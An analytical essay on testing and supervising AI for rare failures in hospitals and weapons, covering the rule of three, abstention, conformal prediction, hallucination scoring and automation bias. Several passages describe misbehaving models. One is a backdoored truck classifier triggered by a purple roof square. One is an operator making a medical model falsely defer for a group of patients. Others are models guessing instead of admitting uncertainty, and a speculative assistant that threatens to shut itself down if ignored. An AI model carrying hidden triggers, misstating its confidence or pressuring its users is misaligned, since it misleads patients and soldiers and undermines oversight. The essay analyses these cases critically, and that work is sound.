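A model's errors may be easier to predict from another model's errors than from human intuition. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of Kelly and colleagues' 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one language test on which all 32 models disagreed with the human answer, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. This doesn't prove that the models share a flaw, because some items may be harder than others. But a hospital using a second model to check the first could still catch far fewer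 errors than their separate accuracy scores suggest.

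## Can testing or a system's own uncertainty reveal rare failures in advance?

Testing can show that a model seldom fails on cases like those in the test, but ruling out a rare failure takes a very large number of cases. People can also use a model's uncertainty to decide which cases a person should review. This helps least when the model is confident but wrong, as the hypothetical lung classifier was about the woman's sarcoma.

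### How many tests does it take?

Suppose that a model gets *n* test cases right and none wrong. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>.

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is 2.996, or roughly 3. So if the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate and call this shortcut the rule of three.

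If a model passes all of 1,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails in at most about 3 of every 1,000 cases. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 tests if it passes them all, or about 474,000 if it fails one. A developer who repairs the model after a failure has to start again with new cases, because the repair may have corrected the model's answers only on the old ones.

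These figures apply to the average over all cases. If a condition affects 1 patient in 10,000, a random test of 10,000 patients has about a 37 per cent chance of including nobody with it. If the test includes one such patient and the model gets the diagnosis right, the upper bound on its failure rate for that condition is still 95 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 patients with the condition, and a developer sampling at random would have to screen about 3 million people to find them.

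The tests must also be independent, so 300 frames from a video of one truck count for much less than 300 tests.

### Why nobody can sample a future war

The rule of three also assumes that the test cases are representative of those the model will be used on. A hospital can come close by testing on last year's patients, but an army has no comparable set of cases for a war that has not started, because it may not know the terrain, the season or the enemy's equipment. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain may struggle in a jungle, as Project Maven's algorithms did in the Philippines.

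The bound of 3/*n* is less reliable in war because it applies only to a fixed mix of inputs, which an enemy can change. A flaw that appeared in none of 300,000 tests could then affect every vehicle in a column. Simulators let an army run huge numbers of tests, but the resulting bound applies to a real war only as far as the designers correctly guessed what that war would look like.

The US military grades new equipment on a scale of nine Technology Readiness Levels. Carchidi (2026) explains in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* that levels 1 to 3 cover basic research, 4 to 6 cover testing and validation, and 7 to 9 run from a prototype demonstration in an operational environment to actual use. Browne and Bailey object that a model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution. The rule of three supports their objection. If a model in a demonstration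 succeeded in all 20 of 20 independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

They propose five further requirements, and a system would have to meet a minimum standard on each:

- **Alignment:** the system keeps to its commanders' goals and the rules of engagement.
- **Justified confidence:** test results, including results from edge cases and deliberate attacks, support trusting it.
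- **Governance:** someone oversees the system throughout its life and can shut it down.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data suit the mission.
- **Human readiness:** operators know what the system can and cannot do.

The framework would make it harder to approve a system on the basis of one good demonstration. Decision-makers would still have to set the acceptable failure rate and decide, for instance, whether a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable in a system that controls a weapon or only in one that makes recommendations. Testers can't collect data from the next war, so the framework can justify confidence in a system only under the conditions they thought of.

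Carchidi wants a US government working group to consider "Autonomy Readiness Levels" for civilian systems that act on their own in changing conditions. He argues that complex learned models have no guaranteed performance, and that a safety-critical system must be both accurate and consistent. Consistency alone would not be enough, since the lung classifier gives the same wrong answer every time.

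### Aimed tests, permitted conditions and monitoring

Developers can make better use of a limited number of tests by focusing on the groups of cases they are worried about. For example, they could collect 300 scans of a dangerous tumour from specialist hospitals and report the model's error rate on those scans separately. If they also know how common the tumour is, they can use the weighted sum described earlier to calculate the effect on the overall error rate. But they can only do this for groups that someone has already identified. Nobody could have targeted collapsed lungs without chest drains until a radiologist noticed that the drains mattered.

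Safety engineers can also work backwards from the harm they are willing to accept. Pai does this for the system that warns pilots about no-entry signs. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. This limit is fairly lenient because the pilots remain the main safeguard. The system needs to detect the sign in 6 of 12 images, so it would just meet the limit if the model missed the sign in 12.4 per cent of individual images. Pai sets the maximum miss rate per image at 10 per cent to leave a margin.

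The developer must then measure the model's miss rate accurately enough to confirm the margin. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images would keep the measured rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger discrepancy. By the rule of three, testing the whole system directly would take 15,000 taxi operations without a failure. Collecting the images would probably be much cheaper, but the calculation that links them to the limit assumes that misses on successive images are independent. The direct test doesn't assume this about images within one operation, so it could expose a sign that the model misses 12 times in a row.

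Another response is to state the conditions in which people may use the model. Aviation engineers call this description the operational design domain, and Pai notes that it should include how often each kind of input occurs. His analysis assumes that the camera works properly and that nothing in view could be mistaken for a no-entry sign.

Such limits work well when staff can check them before using the model. Epic's newer sepsis model, for example, is unreliable for some new patients without a blood count, and a nurse can see whether a patient has had one. A technician knows which scanner took an image. But a hospital cannot restrict a classifier to patients without rare tumours, because it would need the diagnosis to apply the rule.

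Monitoring after release can reveal failures that no practical test would have found. A group of hospitals that reads a million scans a year would see about 20 cases of the woman's tumour, five times as many as the training set contained. The hospitals would learn from those cases only if someone compared the model's output with the final diagnosis, which may come months later. Browne and Bailey add that a model can stop being ready for use after approval if its performance drifts or its developers retrain it. They recommend giving operators a way to report problems and writing contracts that let the military inspect and update what it has bought. Monitoring can protect later patients or civilians, but it detects a failure only after it has affected someone.

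### What abstention removes and what it leaves

A model can avoid some errors during use by abstaining when its confidence is low. To set this up, a developer runs the model on labelled cases it did not train on and ranks them by the model's confidence. The developer then chooses a cut-off, often based on how many cases staff have time to review. Once deployed, the model decides the cases above the cut-off and passes the rest to a person.

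Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients and makes 26 errors, 20 on common conditions and 6 on rare ones. Many errors on common conditions occur near the boundary between two diagnoses, where confidence is low. If the model defers the 100 cases it is least confident about, it may avoid all 20 errors on common conditions. But if it was confident in the six wrong diagnoses of rare conditions, those errors remain.

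The model now makes 6 errors in 900 decisions, so its error rate has fallen from 2.6 to 0.67 per cent. This is a large improvement for the hospital if the staff handle the deferred cases well. But the six remaining errors are all in patients with rare conditions, and deferral has not helped them. If there are ten such patients, the model's error rate for them is still 60 per cent.

With a perfect ranking, the 26 errors would have the lowest confidence, and the model could avoid them all by deferring only 26 cases. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, analyses how far real models fall short of this ideal and finds that better calibration alone can't correct a bad ranking. A developer who finds that the model is overconfident might lower every stated 97 per cent to 90 and every 90 to 80. The numbers may then match the model's accuracy better, but the cases are still in the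 same order, so the same 100 go to the staff.

A different measure of uncertainty can change the order. Rabanser saves versions of a model at several points during training and compares their predictions on each case. The predictions may differ where the training examples leave the answer open, as in the gap in the toy curve. This method takes much less computation than training several separate models, and it performed well across many kinds of task. It would be less useful against a shortcut, because versions that had all learned to rely on the ground would all classify a bus on a dirt road as a truck.

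Rabanser also shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty without lowering its accuracy much. The operator of a medical model could make it report artificially low confidence for a group of patients, and so deny them an answer while appearing cautious. A hospital that relies on abstention therefore has reason to check which patients the model gives no answer for, as well as how many.

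### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how likely one answer looks compared with the others, while a detector of unfamiliar inputs estimates how unusual the input is. In one common design, the developer stores the features that the network extracted from each training image. The detector measures how far a new image's features are from their nearest neighbours in that collection and flags the image if the distance exceeds a limit. The developer might set the limit so that the detector flags 5 per cent of ordinary images.

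Such a detector would probably have flagged the unusually smooth tumour that the simplified lung classifier got wrong, because almost no training examples had similar edges.

A good detector added to the model that assessed 1,000 patients might flag 9 of the 10 patients with rare conditions and 5 per cent of the other 990, sending staff about 59 cases. These would include five or six of the six rare errors, all of which the confidence ranking had missed. The detector would catch few of the 20 common errors because those patients do not look unusual, so it works best alongside the confidence ranking.

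Real detectors may do much worse than this. A new scanner can make every image look unfamiliar without making the diagnosis any harder. A rare tumour can have nearly the same extracted features as a common scar if the network has learned during training to ignore the detail that distinguishes them.

Some monitors examine a stream of inputs as well as single ones. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, built one that doesn't need correct answers for comparison. When they used it to decide when a model should abstain, errors fell by 28 per cent. On texts about climate, its readings also had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's errors up to six years later. That is useful early warning, but abstention still left most of the errors in place.

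Unfamiliar conditions can also affect many machines at once. Carchidi describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that knocked out traffic signals. Some of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, and the company's remote staff appear to have been overwhelmed. A plan that can handle 59 deferred cases in 1,000 may fail when all 1,000 are unfamiliar.

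### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often, on average, the set will contain the right one. Suppose that a hospital wants this to happen 95 per cent of the time. It takes 999 labelled scans that the model did not train on and records the probability that the model gave to each correct diagnosis. It then calculates a score for each scan:

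score = 1 − probability given to the correct diagnosis

A high score means that the model gave the correct diagnosis a low probability. The hospital sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 950th as its cut-off. For a new patient, it scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and keeps the diagnoses that score at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.92, the set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 8 per cent. If the model gives 70 per cent to a scar, 20 per cent to an infection and 10 per cent to a tumour, the set contains all three. If it gives 97 per cent to a scar, the set contains only the scar. A large set shows the doctor that the model is uncertain about the diagnosis.

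The guarantee follows from ranking the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, the score for the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950. This holds for any model, though a poor one will produce large sets.

However, the guarantee is an average over patients. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 96 per cent of patients with common conditions and for none of the 1 per cent with rare conditions, then

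average coverage = 0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9504, or about 95 per cent.

The hospital has received exactly what the method promises, and the method has failed every patient with a rare condition.

A hospital can instead calculate a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, which guarantees 95 per cent coverage for each one, but this requires enough labelled cases of each. With only four scans of a tumour, the cut-off would be the fifth-lowest of four scores, which does not exist. To keep the guarantee, the hospital would have to include that tumour in every patient's set until it had at least 19 scans of it.

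No version of the method protects against distribution shift by itself. If patients at another hospital differ from the 999, the argument about ranks no longer holds. In war, an enemy can deliberately invalidate that argument by choosing inputs to fool the model.

### Models that ordinary tests cannot tell apart

Even together, these checks can miss a flaw. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that two models can have the same accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage on the data used to approve them but behave very differently afterwards. Their proof uses a feature that never appears in those data.

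Someone could alter a copy of a truck classifier so that its answer changes only when a vehicle has a purple square on its roof. If no test photograph shows a purple square, the original and the altered copy will give identical answers and confidence on every test photograph, so any statistic calculated from those outputs will also be identical. An enemy who paints purple squares on truck roofs will defeat only the altered copy.

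The proof shows that such pairs can exist, not that they are common. It is already well known that a test can't reveal what a model does with inputs the test lacks, and the proof shows that calibration and conformal coverage can't reliably reveal this either. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting this kind of flaw before use requires access to the model's internal workings. A hospital or army that can only send inputs to a supplier's model and read the replies lacks that access. Even with access, an inspector would have to recognise the extra weight as a problem.

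### Why language models guess

Language models can abstain by saying "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores therefore reward guessing.

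They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, then

expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50 per cent requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90 per cent requires 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but its formula gives 3.) Some university entrance exams already deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the rule added to the established tests, because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence if all the other tests still rewarded guessing.

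Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing useful can still improve its score that way. The new scoring also would not help when a model's confidence is wrong. With a threshold of 95 per cent, a model that was 97 per cent confident about the woman's scan would still answer.

One test that does penalise guessing comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. In October 2026 the company replaced some of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its hallucination rate as

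hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. The table combines figures from that page, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

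| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra got more of the questions right than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Its hallucination rate of 59 per cent does not mean that most of its answers are false, and the rate can be misleading on its own. Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, it was wrong on about 12 per cent of all questions, but those made up more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a hallucination rate of only 8 per cent. A model can get a low rate by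 declining most questions, including many that a better model would answer.

Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer. But the formula also counts errors that a model makes with complete confidence and can't separate them from guesses. Changing the scoring could discourage guesses, but preventing confident errors would require better knowledge or better calibration.

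The range from 4 to 59 per cent also qualifies the argument of Kalai and colleagues. Scoring may encourage guessing, but developers can evidently resist that incentive, since some of their models abstain far more than others even though all these developers face much the same public tests.

Some scoring has begun to reward models for abstaining when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10 per cent of the weight in its overall index of model ability, and avoiding hallucinations 5 per cent. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and would get a quarter of the other 40 right by guessing. On accuracy alone, guessing raises its score from 60 to 70. On the combined weights, if the hallucination component is 1 minus the hallucination rate, abstaining on all 40 earns 6 + 5 = 11 points, while guessing earns 7 + 0 = 7.

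### Which methods also catch reasoning errors?

Tests count wrong answers regardless of their cause, so the rule of three also applies to reasoning errors. Targeted tests that change a decisive fact in a familiar case can also help. Conformal prediction likewise depends only on the final answer, so it covers reasoning errors on average but doesn't show which step was wrong.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are much less useful here. In the altered transfusion case, the parents have already agreed to treatment, but nearly every word matches the well-known version. A detector that measured similarity to past examples would probably classify it as ordinary, even though that similarity leads the models to the wrong answer.

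A model that starts from a false premise may also report misleadingly high confidence because its later steps are sound. If it wrongly states that the parents refuse treatment, for example, high confidence in everything that follows may be justified. Running the model again will not reveal the false premise if the model repeats it every time.

A more direct method is to check each of the model's premises against the patient's notes, then check whether each conclusion follows from them. This can find a reasoning error even when the model is confident and the case looks familiar, provided that the model's written steps produced its answer.

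## Can human supervision catch these errors, and when should a machine decide?

A person usually has to check a model's premises against the notes, or its output against the scan. People can catch both statistical failures and reasoning errors, but only under conditions that busy hospitals and armed forces often fail to provide. In experiments, people have accepted wrong advice from machines and ignored good advice, so adding a human check does not always make a system safer.

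### What a supervisor needs

To catch an error, a supervisor needs information that did not come from the machine, time to examine it, the skill to interpret it and some reason to doubt the output. Suppose a radiologist has to approve the lung classifier's reports. She has the woman's scan, and the earlier one from March is on file. If the hospital allows her 30 seconds per patient, she will not open the March scan. If she has spent years approving reports instead of reading scans, she may no longer recognise an unusual tumour. An output of "no malignancy" at 97 per cent confidence also gives her little reason to doubt it.

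A human supervisor can't rely on the machine to indicate when its results may be wrong. Stadelmann points out that models typically report wrong results with too much confidence, and concludes that someone able to verify a result independently must do so. The operator who approved the Patriot system's attack on a US Navy jet in 2003 had the authority to refuse, but did not check the evidence himself.

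Engineers say a system has a "human in the loop" when a person must approve each action. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times in March 2026 that making approval of a machine's actions a person's only job is a design failure. Nobody can concentrate on a job that is mostly doing nothing, and the person's skills fade.

Dickerson's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with a poorly explained error message until the operator pressed P. The messages were rarely meaningful, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. When software flaws caused real malfunctions, they pressed P as usual, and one operator unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. There were six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. These were ordinary software faults, not statistical failures,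 but an operator who presses a key out of habit would not catch a learned model's error either.

Better models may make this problem worse. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) cites John Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users stop paying attention. This can happen, but only if vigilance falls faster than the error rate. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of the errors. Errors then get through in 2 per cent of cases. If a better model is wrong in 3 per cent of cases, but its supervisor trusts it and catches only 20 per cent of the errors, they get through in 2.4 per cent of cases. If the model is wrong in just 1 per cent of cases, the same supervisor lets errors through in only 0.8 per cent.

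### Why both kinds of error are hard to question

When an image classifier fails, its supervisor has no reasoning to check. Software can highlight the pixels that most affected the output, but a radiologist still won't know why the model classified the highlighted region as harmless. To find the error, she has to read the whole scan without relying on the classifier, which takes up most of the time it was supposed to save.

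Written reasoning gives a supervisor more to check, but it can also make a bad recommendation look careful. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) describes a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab. Asked whether she could continue treatment, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next infusion more slowly, after drugs to prevent a reaction and with checks of her vital signs every 15 minutes. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, because guidance calls for stopping the drug after such a severe reaction. A supervisor who checked only whether Gemini's precautions were sensible would have missed the error, which was continuing the drug at all.

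Omissions are even easier to miss because, as Wu and colleagues observe, a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to a complete one. To catch an omission, the supervisor has to work out separately what the answer should have contained.

Some outputs can't be checked against a right answer at the time. Pfaff notes that a soldier can, at least in principle, verify that an object labelled as a tank is a tank, but can't verify a plan or a prediction of an enemy's intentions in the same way. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was sound, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff therefore wants commanders to judge whether the whole team of people and machines notices relevant changes, explains them plausibly and revises its explanations as events unfold. This seems sensible for a headquarters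 running a campaign, but it is less useful for a single decision to strike, which has to be made before any feedback arrives.

### Two experiments on automation bias

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

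When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the most experienced 46 per cent. The most experienced radiologists had the images and the training to judge for themselves, but they seem to have lacked a reason to doubt the suggestion.

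The experiment does not show how many cancers clinics would miss with a real product, which should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Readers would then have fewer chances to be misled, but they might also trust the product more.

In the security field, Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make a soldier trust it more, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

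### How harmful is medical advice from AI?

Those experiments tested how people respond to advice, but supervision also depends on how often the advice is dangerous. Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM test to measure this. Its 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, are based on real questions that primary care doctors sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, with identifying details altered. Specialists added 1,000 variants by choosing ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history.

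The researchers then listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each action on a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 9 (very beneficial). A system committed an error of commission if it recommended a harmful action, and an error of omission if it left out a beneficial one. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed that it was.

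The study tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors, so a supervisor who looked only for dangerous recommendations would have missed most of them.

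Every model scored lower on the variants. The correct advice had not changed, so irrelevant details must have affected the answers. The clinical tools' scores dropped less than the general models' scores did.

These figures describe what could happen if someone followed the advice as though it were complete, not rates of injury. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The grading software also often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

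The comparison with doing nothing supports using AI where a patient would otherwise get no care. But most patients would otherwise get care from a person, and for them the comparison is a weak test, because a doctor had thought all of these cases worth consulting a specialist about.

Wu and colleagues therefore also tested 101 US doctors in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases. For two of them, the doctor could use ordinary references but no AI. For another two, the doctor could consult GPT-5.4, and for the last two, any resource at all. The researchers randomised the order and scored the plans with

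score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Both give severe errors 24 times the weight of mild ones. A plan with 90 per cent precision that included only half of the appropriate actions would score 0.64.

The doctors did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but even with its help they scored below many of the AI systems working alone. Some hardly used it, and those who did use it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left out appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their own plans and its advice alone, so the doctors had evidently thought of some things that were not in its advice.

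The scoring may have put the doctors at a disadvantage. Eight language models wrote the initial list of actions for the specialists to rate, so a doctor's unusual but good idea might have earned no credit. Busy doctors may also write shorter plans than a model and leave out routine steps, although they were told to be complete.

### Does a human check always add safety?

The trial is evidence against the idea that a human check always adds safety. A person who can reject a machine's errors can also reject its good advice. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and *s* is the share of its right answers that the supervisor spoils, then

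remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

The check reduces errors only if *ec*, the share of cases the supervisor corrects, is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the share the supervisor spoils. If the machine is wrong in 30 per cent of cases and the supervisor corrects half of those errors, the check helps as long as the supervisor spoils fewer than 21 per cent of the right answers. If the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the supervisor still corrects half, that limit falls to about 1 per cent. As machines improve, supervisors therefore have to be more selective about overruling them to avoid adding errors.

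However, the doctors in the trial wrote their own plans with a model's help, whereas supervisors would approve or veto a finished plan. The trial shows that good advice can be left out when a person controls the final plan, but not how many dangerous recommendations doctors would have stopped. An average score can also hide the value of catching a rare but obvious error, such as a dose 100 times too high.

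One possible remedy is for doctors to write a plan first, then look at the model's recommendations and give a reason for each one they leave out. Writing the plan first would keep their judgement independent, and giving reasons would make omissions visible. This would take more time, though, and the trial did not test it.

### When one error reaches every patient

A hospital that replaces many doctors with one model also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same unusual presentation of a disease. If each sees a different doctor, and each doctor independently has a 30 per cent chance of missing it, the doctors will miss about 300 cases, and almost always between 250 and 350.

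Now suppose that all 1,000 patients see the same model, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that it misreads this presentation. For simplicity, assume that it gets either all of these patients right or all of them wrong. Then

average number missed = 0.20 × 1,000 + 0.80 × 0 = 200.

The model misses fewer cases on average, 200 out of 1,000, but it has a four-in-five chance of missing none and a one-in-five chance of missing all of them.

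If every missed case does the same harm and nothing else matters, missing 200 is better than missing 300. But a thousand errors at once may do more damage than the same number spread over many years and places, particularly if they overwhelm intensive care units. They may also go unnoticed for longer, because a single model gives identical reports on similar patients, without the disagreements between doctors that might lead someone to ask why.

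Second opinions work differently too. If a second doctor examined each patient independently, and one positive finding was enough for a diagnosis, the two doctors would miss about 90 cases. Running the same model again would leave the average number of missed cases at 200. If a doctor with a 30 per cent miss rate read each scan without seeing the model's output, the average would fall to 60, with 300 missed in the bad case. But if the doctor saw the output first and found only a quarter of the cases the model had missed, 750 would still be missed in the bad case.

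Using different models can also spread the risk. If two models had independent 20 per cent chances of misreading the presentation, and each handled half of the patients, the average number of missed cases would still be 200, but the chance of missing all 1,000 would fall from 20 to 4 per cent. Wu and colleagues found some support for using different models in NOHARM, where a model that reviewed the work of other companies' models scored 2.6 percentage points better, on average, than one that reviewed its own. But the choice of final reviewer mattered more, and a weak one could make the advice worse.

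One advantage of shared failure is that a developer can correct it for everybody at once. In this simplified example, testing the model on a single patient with the unusual presentation would reveal whether it misreads all of them, but someone would have to think of that test. Doctors' errors aren't fully independent either, since a misleading textbook can cause the same mistake in many hospitals.

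In war, an opponent can exploit a flaw that many machines share. If 1,000 drones run the same software, a paint pattern that fools one may fool all of them at once. Human gunners would probably not all make the same mistake, and some would learn from others' errors during the battle.

### Should a machine ever decide?

Cummings doubts that generative AI can reason reliably and wants a moratorium on using it to control weapons, even as an assistive tool. The moratorium would last until developers can predict when hallucinations are likely and have access to realistic test sites. She does not require developers to eliminate hallucinations, since engineers could work around predictable ones. If they knew that a vision system tended to detect nonexistent objects in tunnel shadows, for example, they could fit brighter headlights.

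She does not think human supervision can substitute for such knowledge. People who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and tend to accept whatever the machine recommends. Sometimes supervisors have no time to intervene. In 2023 a Russian jet flew close to a US MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself, and delays prevented its remote supervisors from saving it.

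Cummings also raises the main objection to the moratorium, that some failures appear only in real use. Self-driving cars sometimes brake hard for objects that do not exist, and nobody knew how common this was until the cars were on public roads. If a weapon were kept in simulation, similar faults would stay hidden for longer. In response, she proposes a national research programme on hallucinations, as well as physical test ranges where systems can face difficult conditions without endangering the public. These would help, but no test range can reproduce tactics an enemy has not yet used, so some risk would remain whenever the moratorium ended.

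*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, recommends rigorous testing and governance rather than outright bans. This is less of a reversal than it may seem, because the recommendation covers AI-enabled weapons in general and the paper still describes generative AI as highly unsuitable for them. Together, the two papers would allow a well-tested classifier in a weapon but exclude a language model, at least for now.

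The distinction is useful, but a classifier can also assign high confidence to a wrong label for an unfamiliar object. Cummings suggests that AI could succeed when there is little uncertainty, as when it strikes a building on a sunny day. The school in Minab was a building at a known location, but the error was in the records, and good visibility does not help when the records are wrong about what a building contains.

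Stadelmann accepts AI in military decisions but considers human oversight alone inadequate, citing psychological research in which people without a meaningful part in a decision get bored and start approving mechanically. Stadelmann proposes "colearning", in which the machine learns from people's feedback and explains its findings in ways that help people understand and challenge them. A European project is developing the idea for critical networks.

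Colearning addresses two of a supervisor's needs, skill and a reason to doubt the machine. It also complicates testing, because a model that keeps learning is no longer the one its developers tested. Stadelmann also imagines, explicitly as speculation, a small combat team with its own AI assistant, which might shut itself down permanently if the soldiers ignored it too often. This threat could increase automation bias, because soldiers who feared losing the assistant would have a motive to follow bad advice.

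The case for letting machines decide more often starts with human error. Wu and colleagues ask what the alternative to AI would be, since specialists are scarce in many places and delay also harms patients. They expect health systems to move towards a "human on the loop", who monitors and audits a system without reviewing every output. They also doubt that people can keep reviewing every case as the number of recommendations grows.

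Evidence from real patients is encouraging but limited. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults described their symptoms to Google's system AMIE before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. A doctor watched every conversation by video link and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, but never needed to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. Evaluators who did not know which treatment plans were AMIE's found no significant difference in safety between its plans and those of the patients' doctors, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

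None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but by the rule of three the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. The patients' own doctors, who could read AMIE's conversation and suggested diagnoses before the appointment, made the actual decisions. The study therefore supports using AMIE to prepare for an appointment, but not yet to replace one. This kind of supervision also needs a doctor for every conversation, so it can't do much to relieve a shortage of doctors.

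The case for replacing a human decision is strongest when the machine has done less harm than people on the same kinds of cases. The comparison should include the arrangement the hospital would really use, such as a tired doctor with a model, not just an ideal doctor or a model alone. It should also separate out rare conditions, because a model that prevents many common errors could still cause more deaths among people with unusual tumours. Even then, a machine's decision is easier to defend if someone will notice an error in time to reverse it, which is sometimes possible with a misread scan but not with a missile strike.

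An army can seldom tell in advance whether a weapon would do less harm than its operators, because it has no sample of cases from the next war. That uncertainty is a reason to leave irreversible decisions to people when they have time to check, though it is not evidence that the weapon would do more harm. People defending against incoming missiles may not have time to check.

### What US rules require

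US military policy already makes some allowance for that difference. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive defines its categories mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. An operator selects the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but a person can halt the attack. Other autonomous weapons need no further human action once someone has activated them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) compares these levels with the more familiar terms, humans in or on the loop.

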